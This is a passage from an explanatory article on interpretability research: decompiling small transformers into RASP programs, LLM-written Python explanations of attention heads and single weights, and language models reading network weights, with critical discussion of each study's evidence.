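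Match accuracy still compares only outputs, and it shows that the program is sufficient. The program's tables come from the model's own weights, so the program is tied more closely to the mechanism than an automaton built from a network's outputs. But the learned constants and refitted MLPs give the search some freedom to improve the match, the weakness Drori found in pruned circuits. The researchers also test each program on the same kind of inputs they used for pruning. These are mostly random sequences of up to 150 tokens, so they cover more cases than Drori's ten names, but the test could still miss differences on unusual inputs.

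### Copying a string

In one task, the model receives a string of different numbers followed by a separator, and has to copy the string. This is the program from a model with two layers and one head in each, with clearer variable names and without the extra rules for special tokens:

```
s1         = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
previous   = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2         = select(q=token, k=previous, op=(k==q))
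next       = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits     = project(next, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits + bias)
```

The first two lines record the preceding token at every position. Suppose the model has copied the first number of 14, 23, 6, 9:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |
| Previous token | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator |

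The current token, at position 6, is 14. The third line finds a position whose previous token is 14, in this case position 2, and the fourth line copies the 23 from there. The bias favors the end-of-string token when there is nothing left to copy.

This is the induction-head pattern again, now in a transformer with ordinary design and training. Every operation in this program has a name. The program also shows when this copying method must fail. In the string 14, 23, 14, 6, two positions follow a 14, so the program would retrieve a mixture of 23 and 6.

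### Checking brackets to depth four

Another model has to list which symbols may come next in a string of brackets, where `a` opens a bracket, `b` closes one, and no more than four can be open at once. Its program has four lines:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits     = project(new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits)
```

The first line has no selector, so it averages evenly over all tokens so far and gives the shares of `a`, `b` and the start token. The second line turns the shares into a score for each symbol, according to these rules:

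- `a` may follow if (share of a) − (share of b) < 4 · (share of start)
- `b` may follow if the share of a is larger than the share of b
- the string may end if the two shares are equal

After four opening brackets, the shares are 0.8 for `a`, 0 for `b` and 0.2 for the start token. The difference of 0.8 isn't less than 4 × 0.2, so a fifth `a` is illegal. If a `b` follows, the shares become 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. The difference is now 0.5, which is less than 4 × 0.17, so another `a` is legal.

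OpenAI's nested-list circuit also averages over brackets, but it compares the average with a fixed threshold and so makes mistakes on long lists. Here the threshold depends on the start token's share, which shrinks at the same rate as the other shares, so the rule is correct at any length. The margins do get narrower, and after about 100 tokens one bracket changes the difference by only 0.01. That may be why the model's accuracy falls from 100 percent on strings of up to 50 tokens to 98.3 percent on strings of 101 to 150.

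The code alone doesn't contain this rule, because its second line is a trained MLP that no named function could replace. Huang and colleagues worked out the MLP's thresholds by examining sample inputs and outputs. Counting the program as four lines therefore makes it look simpler than it is.

The sorting program also needs a person to interpret it. Its attention table gives the highest scores to keys slightly larger than the query, so after writing 9 the model mostly retrieves the next larger number, and an MLP then picks the strongest candidate. When no larger number is left, the attention spreads out, which causes the MLP to end the list. Neither operation has a name in the library, but both are easy to understand from their heatmaps.

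### Which models they could decompile

Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a model as generalizing to longer inputs if it got at least 90 percent of the group of longest test inputs right.

| Tasks | Generalized to longer inputs | Decompiled | Did not generalize | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
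| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

A formal language is a set of strings that follow a fixed rule, such as the legal bracket strings above. The three algorithmic failures were on binary addition, parity (whether the number of 1s is even), and copying strings with repeated symbols.

The successful programs are often very short. For the task of finding the most frequent token, a one-layer model's 56-line program and a four-layer model's 16,201,616-line program both shrank to the same three lines.

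### Short programs and longer inputs

The researchers expected this split because Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if the task has a short RASP program that works at every length. The copying program shows why this is plausible. Its rule doesn't depend on the length of the string, so a network that has learned it on 50 tokens can use it on 150, while one that has memorized what to do at each position can't handle the longer string.

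Much of the theory uses C-RASP, a dialect whose programs count tokens and compare the counts. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that generalization is guaranteed for tasks with a C-RASP program, but only for an idealized learner, in which a series of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs settles on one algorithm. According to *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026), a program that refers to positions, as the copying program does with "one position before", also needs a model with absolute position embeddings, the kind Huang and colleagues used.

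The guarantee doesn't specify how long the training inputs have to be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that for C-RASP in general, the required length grows faster than any computable function. That is hard to reconcile with models that train on 50-token inputs and work on 150-token inputs. The same paper proves an exponential bound for a fragment of C-RASP that is as expressive as fixed-precision transformers. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) gives a bound on the amount of training data that is exponential in the size of the smallest program in certain fragments. If that bound reflects real training, each operation added to the program can multiply the data needed.

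These results describe which tasks transformers should be able to generalize on, but they don't show that a trained transformer contains the short program. Decompilation is the most direct evidence so far that some do.

### How far the evidence goes

The eight-for-eight result applies to a selected group of models. Huang and colleagues varied the layers, heads, width, learning rate and dropout across 108 combinations, and for each task they kept the model that generalized best. They also kept some others, which provide better evidence because they allow comparisons within the same task. For copying, a two-layer model and a four-layer model were both perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens. The researchers could decompile the two-layer model, which got 99.1 percent of the longest inputs right, but not the four-layer model, which got none of them right.

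They also trained ten models per task that differed only in their random seed:

| Task | Generalized | Decompiled | Different circuits | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent token | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
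| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

How well a model generalizes is strongly linked here to whether it can be decompiled, but at least six of the 80 models are exceptions, including at least three that generalized poorly and still yielded short programs.

Failed decompilations are harder to interpret, because the network may contain no short program or the method may have missed one. Decompilation failed for five formal languages on which the model generalized. The model was right on every test string, but replacing the layer normalization with a constant changed its predictions too much. One of these languages is brackets to depth three. The method worked for depths two, four and twelve, so the depth-three model very likely counts brackets too but relies on the normalization in some way. According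 to theory, C-RASP has no program for another of the five languages, and the model's perfect score there may only mean that the test strings were too easy.

To check whether layer normalization was the only obstacle, the researchers restored it and pruned again. Most of the models that had failed still needed a large share of their connections. This fits the idea that these models compute in a more tangled way, though the pruning algorithm may have missed smaller circuits.

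A program also has to match the model on long inputs, where a model that doesn't generalize makes erratic mistakes. Six models were nearly perfect on up to 50 tokens but failed on longer inputs. When Huang and colleagues required a match only up to 50 tokens, they could decompile three of the six. They still couldn't decompile the other three, despite those models' accuracy at that length. The addition model, by contrast, got only half of its answers right even on short inputs. It never learned to add, so we learn little from the failure to find an addition program in it.

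Huang and colleagues reply that nobody should expect to decompile models that don't generalize, and that the failures are a finding about transformers rather than a flaw in the method. They concede that the method can miss a short program if a model depends on its layer normalization or its MLPs can't be split, but they consider this uncommon. But the method failed on five of 14 languages, which is a high rate for something uncommon, unless those five models contain no short program.

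Running the method on networks known to contain a short program would show how often it misses one. Tracr can produce such networks, but they lack layer normalization, which is where the method most often fails.

### Programs and circuits as descriptions

Unlike a circuit, a program specifies the operation each part of the network performs. Huang and colleagues also argue that circuits are usually tied to one prompt template and one input length. In the copying task, the token to copy can be anywhere, so a circuit drawn position by position would connect the answer to every earlier token. The program replaces these connections with one *select* and one *aggregate*. Their objection applies less to OpenAI's pruned circuits, which use the same nodes at every position.

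Programs can also reveal that two networks do the same thing. The ten models that find the most frequent token had seven different circuits after pruning but only one program, because the program is the same whichever head does the averaging. The sorting models had one circuit but two programs, since the same connections can carry different operations.

### Prospects for language models

In *Decompiling Transformers*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues limit their claim to small models and simple tasks. They think it unlikely that a whole language model could be a simple RASP program, because its training data covers so much grammar and world knowledge. A language model might still contain short programs for particular algorithmic tasks. Researchers have found induction heads, which do the same job as the copying program, in real language models, but Huang and colleagues haven't tried to extract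 such a program from a real language model.

Layer normalization may be a smaller obstacle than it seems, since Baroni and colleagues showed in 2025 that trained language models can be fine-tuned to work with a linear replacement with little loss in performance. Model size is a larger obstacle. The exact program for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, would have about 6 × 10³² lines by the same formula that gives 16,201,616 lines for four layers, so nearly all the pruning would have to happen before the model is split into paths. The tables would also grow. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single token-by-token table has 2.5 billion entries, and a person could read it only if a named pattern could replace it.

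## Code written by language models to explain attention heads and weights

Huang and colleagues decompile a transformer by rewriting all of it as code, which would take far too many lines for a real language model. In 2026, two groups instead explained a language model one small part at a time. They showed a second language model how the part behaves, had it write a short Python function to predict that behavior, and tested the function on new text. One group used this method to explain attention heads, and the other used it to explain single weights.

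A language model infers the code from examples, so the tests are the only evidence that the code is right. In a decompiled RASP program, by contrast, the tables come from the network's own weights.

### Programs that predict where a head attends

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) presents programs for all 1,664 attention heads in BERT-base, GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. Each program takes a sentence and returns an attention matrix with one row per token. The row lists the share of attention that the token gives to each token in the sentence.

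The researchers ran each model on short children's stories and recorded its attention. For each head, they gave Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, a summary of the strongest attention weights and asked it to write a program that matched the head's attention. They then gave it the sentences on which its program did best and worst, had it revise the program once, and kept whichever version did better on held-out sentences. The whole library of programs cost about $150 to generate.

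In the example sentence for one GPT-2 head, nearly every token attends to itself. The word "everywhere" gives itself a share of 1.000, and the final period gives itself 0.968. A minimal program for this head could be:

```
def predict_attention_map(sentence):
    tokens = gpt2_tokenize(sentence)
    attention = np.eye(len(tokens))
    return tokens, attention
```

The third line makes a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Other programs look for the previous token, the first token or a grammatical relation, and can call language-processing libraries to find it.

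To score a program, Hayes and colleagues compare its matrix Â with the real matrix A using intersection over union:

score = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

Suppose a sentence has two tokens, and the program predicts that both attend only to the first:

| | Real | Predicted | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 to token 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Token 1 to token 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 to token 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
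| Token 2 to token 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The score is 1.7/2.3, or 0.74. The program misplaces 0.3 of the second token's attention, which is 15 percent of the attention in the sentence. Because every row sums to one, the score always equals (1 − m)/(1 + m), where m is the misplaced share. A score of 0.69 means that about 18 percent of the attention is misplaced, and 0.79 means about 12 percent.

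### How well the programs fit

For each head, Hayes and colleagues searched the library for the program with the highest score. The best programs scored an average of 69 percent for GPT-2, 74 percent for TinyLlama and 79 percent for Llama-3B, and beat random and uniform attention in every model. BERT's heads were the hardest to fit. BERT lets tokens attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which allows more attention patterns.

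The appendix gives lower averages for two of these models, 61 percent for GPT-2 and 67 percent for TinyLlama, without explaining the difference. It also describes Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate compared with GPT-2's, which seems to conflict with the claim that larger models are easier to fit. The exact averages are therefore uncertain.

The best program for a head was one that Claude had written for a different head in 95.8 percent of cases for GPT-2 and 99.9 percent for TinyLlama. Programs written for the head itself had an average score of only 46 percent in GPT-2 and 28 percent in TinyLlama. A score of 28 percent means that more than half of the attention is in the wrong place. Much of the success therefore came from searching a large library, and Claude's reading of a particular head's examples was often wrong.

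A program that fits a head is a testable claim about it, but some programs are so general that they fit many heads. In GPT-2, a substantial share of the well-fitted heads attend mainly to the first token. A head must attend to something even when no token is relevant, and the first token is often the default. In Llama-3B, a few recurring programs dominate.

Hayes and colleagues note that many Llama-3B heads attend mostly to the first token but occasionally do something else. A program can score well on such a head and still miss its more interesting behavior. Suppose that in a 20-token sentence, 19 tokens attend only to the first token, and the head uses the last token to retrieve a matching word from earlier in the text. A program that always picks the first token misplaces 1/20 of the attention and scores 0.90, even though it misses the retrieval.

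### Replacing heads with programs

A high score shows only that two matrices look alike. To find out whether the differences matter, the researchers put the programs into the models. They replaced the head's attention shares and left the rest of the head alone:

output(i) = Σⱼ program(i, j) vⱼ

The heads were replaced in order of fit, starting with the best. Replacing a quarter of them raised perplexity on the children's stories by an average of 16 percent in the best case. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy, so this adds about 0.15 to the cross-entropy.

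Inserting programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program in a head that attends to the first token, raised perplexity by more than 1,000 percent before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. This shows that the models are sensitive to the attention pattern, but it is a weak baseline, because a wrong pattern can pass misleading information to every later layer.

Comparing the programs with deleting the heads is a harder test. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the effects were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been deleted or replaced. Hayes and colleagues think the heads replaced earliest are largely ones that attend to the first token by default and contribute almost nothing.

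They then tested the models on six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science questions and everyday reasoning. Replacing up to 30 or 40 percent of the heads didn't significantly reduce accuracy, and they conclude that their method can almost completely capture what those heads do. The results don't support such a strong claim, because deleting heads did about as little harm as replacing them until roughly half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's were gone. When accuracy holds up even with a head deleted, it can't show that a program has captured the head's function.

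Each benchmark used 200 questions, so a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and a small loss could go unnoticed. The perplexity results are better evidence, especially in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. A stricter test would put the same first-token program into every head, to see how much the other programs add.

Even a perfect program would explain only part of a head, because the value vectors vⱼ in the formula above still come from the model. The program determines which tokens the head attends to, while the model's weights determine what the head copies from them and where that information goes. For example, the same program could fit two heads that both attend to the previous word, even if one copies the word's meaning and the other its grammatical number.

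The program takes the text as input, whereas the real head works from queries and keys that earlier layers helped to compute. A program that calls a grammar library to find a verb's subject can predict the head's attention without showing how the model identifies subjects. The library's parser may itself be a trained network. In the three-level scheme of Smolensky and colleagues, these programs describe attention at the functional level.

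### When a single weight matters

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim study much smaller parts, single nonzero weights in MLP layers. For each weight, they look for a Python function that takes a text and a position in it and returns true if the weight matters there. The weights come from four models: the weight-sparse Python model of Gao and colleagues, Drori's sparse and dense story models, and the dense Pythia-70m.

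The researchers set the weight to zero and measure the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions at every position in a sample of text. They then collect the positions that account for 90 percent of the total divergence and show them, with eight tokens of context on either side, to a language model, usually Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The language model writes 100 candidate functions, and the researchers keep the one with the highest score.

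One weight in the Python model got this function:

```
def condition(tokens, pos):
    return tokens[pos].strip() in ['import', 'from']
```

To test a function f, the researchers set the weight to zero everywhere except where f is true, and measure the cross-entropy CE_f. They also do the opposite, keeping the weight only where f is false, which gives CE_¬f. If CE₀ is the cross-entropy of the original model and ΔCE is the increase from removing the weight everywhere, then

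recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀)/ΔCE

inverse = 1 − (CE_¬f − CE₀)/ΔCE

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose the original cross-entropy is 2.3400, and removing the weight everywhere raises it to 2.3410. Keeping the weight only where the function is true gives 2.3401, so recovery is 0.9. Keeping it only where the function is false gives 2.3409, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is 0.9, which is above the researchers' threshold of 0.75. For the weight above, recovery was 1 and the inverse was 0.

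Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim introduce the inverse to guard against functions that are true too often, but it doesn't do this well, because a function that is always true gets a perfect score (a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0). In several of their published examples, the two numbers add up to about 1 (0.27 and 0.73, or 0.34 and 0.65), so the inverse adds little information. The inverse would be more useful if the weight's effects at different positions overlapped, so that restoring the weight at either set of positions was enough.

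The main safeguard is that the researchers reject any function that is true at more than half of all positions. A function that picks half the positions at random recovers about half of the weight's effect, so it scores about 0.5 and fails. But a function can still pass while being true at nearly half the positions, so passing the test doesn't mean that a weight has one narrow role.

### Testing the functions on new text

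The best of 100 candidate functions may have scored well by luck, much as some circuits found by search in Drori's experiments worked for the wrong reasons. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore split their text into 12 slices. They write and choose the function using one slice, test it on another, and test it again on the remaining ten. They count a weight as robustly interpretable only if its average score over those ten slices passes the threshold and is reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get.

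| Model | Same text | One new slice | Robust over ten slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The ratio of sparse to dense models' rates grows as the test gets stricter. Drori's sparse model has 1.6 times the rate of his dense one on the text used to write the functions, and more than six times on the robust measure. In the sparse models, 85 to 90 percent of the variation in scores between weights remained after the researchers allowed for differences between slices of text. In Pythia only 47 percent remained, so about half of the apparent differences between its weights came from the choice of text.

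Some published figures for the same work are higher. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 percent as the share of weights in sparse models that have a suitable description, but this range matches no column of the table, and the paper doesn't explain it. The introduction also gives 20 to 30 percent, but only for weights with a large effect on the loss. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, which appears to be a conference abstract of the same study, reports the rates on a single new slice. The robust rates are the safest to quote because a weight can't qualify by doing well on one slice by chance.

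The conclusion that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation counts the zeros as explained. Out of 100,000 weights in the Python model, about 99,000 would be zero, 150 nonzero with a robust function, and 850 nonzero without one. It is fair to say that a zero needs no explanation, but anyone trying to read the network still has to deal with the 850 nonzero weights that have no robust function.

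Better methods may explain some of those 850. When other language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the code, the share of weights that passed changed by up to about 30 percentage points, and stronger models did better. The ranking of the four networks stayed the same, so the comparison between sparse and dense models looks reliable, but the percentages depend partly on which model writes the code.

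Dense weights also have a disadvantage that isn't strictly about readability, which is that each one tends to have a smaller effect on the loss. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal raises the loss by at least 0.0001 have a robust function. The Pythia sample contained no weights with so large an effect, presumably because a dense network spreads its computation over many more weights. Even a correct description may score badly when a weight's effect is near the measurement noise. But the sparse models also did better in a comparison of weights with effects of similar size.

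### What a true-or-false function leaves out

Most of the functions check a single token, for example whether it is a digit or belongs to a short list. Few look beyond two or three neighboring tokens. Looking at more tokens can greatly improve the score, as it did for one weight in the circuit for closing strings. This weight reduces the probability of a closing quote while the string is still open. The best function limited to the current token scored −0.98, because a quote mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the function could also look at the eight preceding tokens, the score rose to 0.83.

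So a weight can fail because its role is hard to express in code. Python functions that check tokens can't easily detect properties such as "this phrase refers to a person", which a language model may well represent.

Single weights can still show details that a neuron's overall activation doesn't. One neuron in Drori's sparse model is most active on verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". Of its 20 most influential input weights, six raise the activation on speech verbs, three lower it on verbs of thinking, and one lowers it on "would" and "could". Another seven respond to punctuation, and the last three have narrower roles, such as detecting the word "as". Not all of these functions pass the threshold, but they suggest that the neuron subtracts evidence for thought from evidence for speech, which a label like "speech verbs" doesn't convey.

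In this example, the researchers looked at the weight's sign to tell whether it raises or lowers the neuron's activation. The function returns only true or false. Its rule about `import` and `from` identifies where the weight matters, but not which next token it affects or whether it makes that token more or less likely. Two weights with opposite effects could have exactly the same function. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say they measure when a weight is active, not what it computes, so their functions can't be chained together into a program that replaces the network.

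Hayes and colleagues' programs can replace part of an attention head's computation, though often a part that hardly matters. The functions for weights have passed a demanding test on new text, but they can only turn an existing weight on or off.

### Code compared with descriptions in words

Researchers usually describe neurons and autoencoder latents in ordinary language. Someone has to interpret such a description before it can be used to make predictions, and in the usual scoring tests a language model does this. *C²R* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, includes a prompt from one of these tests, for a neuron that responds to words for round or circular shapes. The prompt contains 15 passages, one of which mentions a drawing with "two big round holes", and an instruction not to interpret the description too specifically. If the model makes a mistake, the description may be wrong or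 the model may have misread it, and the score doesn't show which.

Code removes this ambiguity because everyone who runs the `import` function on a file gets the same answers. Researchers can use those answers directly in an ablation experiment, and the code is also easier to prove wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that an interpretation is useful for debugging only if an experiment could refute it, which requires predictable effects and clear criteria for success. A score of at least 0.75 on ten new slices of text is one such criterion.

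Descriptions in words can easily be true but useless. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) describe labeling the neurons of the same sparse Python model on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features. Existing labeling tools produced descriptions like "snippets of code", which fits everything this model reads, so they had to write a new tool to get labels such as "for loop and its iterable". A Python function as broad as "snippets of code" would return true everywhere and fail the coverage limit.

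On the other hand, words can express concepts that are hard to program. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, tried a compromise, a small formal language for describing features. A *symbol* matches an exact string, a *lexeme* matches any form of a word, and a *field* matches a category of meaning, such as colors. The expression

`[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`

matches a time followed by "p.m." A computer can't run it alone, because a language model still has to decide what counts as a time, but there is less room for interpretation than in a sentence.

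For features of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, these expressions were about as accurate as two kinds of prose descriptions and shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139. They were also more consistent. When a language model described the same feature again from different examples, it wrote an identical expression 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.2 percent and 0 percent for the two kinds of prose. This consistency makes it easier to notice that two features do the same thing.

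They also asked 24 AI experts to write phrases that would activate a feature and one similar phrase that wouldn't. On 9 of 12 features, the experts did at least as well with the expressions as with prose descriptions. Everyone who saw the expression above included "p.m." in their phrases, while one person who read a prose description took it to mean any time in the evening.

Prose descriptions sometimes did better because they contained more context. One feature was most active on days of the week inside full sentences. The expression for days of the week led people to write single words such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly, while the prose description led them to write longer phrases. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a precise description isn't always the most helpful one for a reader.

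A language model can also write code to test an explanation stated in words. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), an AI agent called HYVE first states what it thinks a component does and which results would support or refute that claim. It then writes and runs Python code that intervenes on the component. If the result refutes the claim, HYVE tries another one, so the final verbal explanation has passed an experiment that could have refuted it.

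### Reading a whole network from its weights

Language models have also begun to translate whole networks into code, as long as the networks are small. In 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a working network directly and read raw weights to determine what a network does. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had Astra write a network that plays a simple version of the video game Breakout. They then asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to separately translate the network into Python. Both models received the weights and the game's source code and could analyze the weights with Python, but they weren't allowed to run the network.

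Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The models' explanations of how the network works also agreed. Two units track the direction of the ball, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Nothing in the network responds to the bricks.

The language models seem to have used the weights rather than simply writing a good Breakout player. They also translated networks that play badly, including one that scored 1 point, compared with about 500 for Astra's, and their programs reproduced those networks' mistakes in every state tested. They succeeded on Astra's network without being told anything about the game.

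This is strong evidence that the code is faithful, but Astra's network was an easy case. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and its decision units have weights of 200 to 1,000, so they are always fully on or fully off. In a network trained on the same game, nearly all the weights are nonzero, and their median size is 0.08. Like the compiled transformers that Thurnherr and Riesen decompiled, Astra's network was built to implement a program.

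Trained networks were much harder to read. On three new games that Goworek and colleagues designed, Astra could use the weights to work out where things were on the board, which a person can also see by plotting the first layer. It mostly missed the rules, such as what each action does, and often named a familiar game instead.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 mixed real analysis with guesswork when it read the middle layers of three small language models. In all 15 attempts, its answer included the attention head that copies earlier text, which measurements had already identified. It also said every time that the training text was English, although one model had been trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Roman letters. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a similar pattern for image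 classifiers, where the language model did the local arithmetic correctly but interpreted the results using familiar examples. In one case, it identified weights that responded to satellite images of forest as a frog.

In these cases, the reliable answers were about structure that someone can check by calculation. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing, writing or compressing networks with 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. The best models could read small networks and write working controllers for simple tasks. They couldn't yet repair a language model by editing its weights, or distinguish impossible edits from difficult but possible ones.
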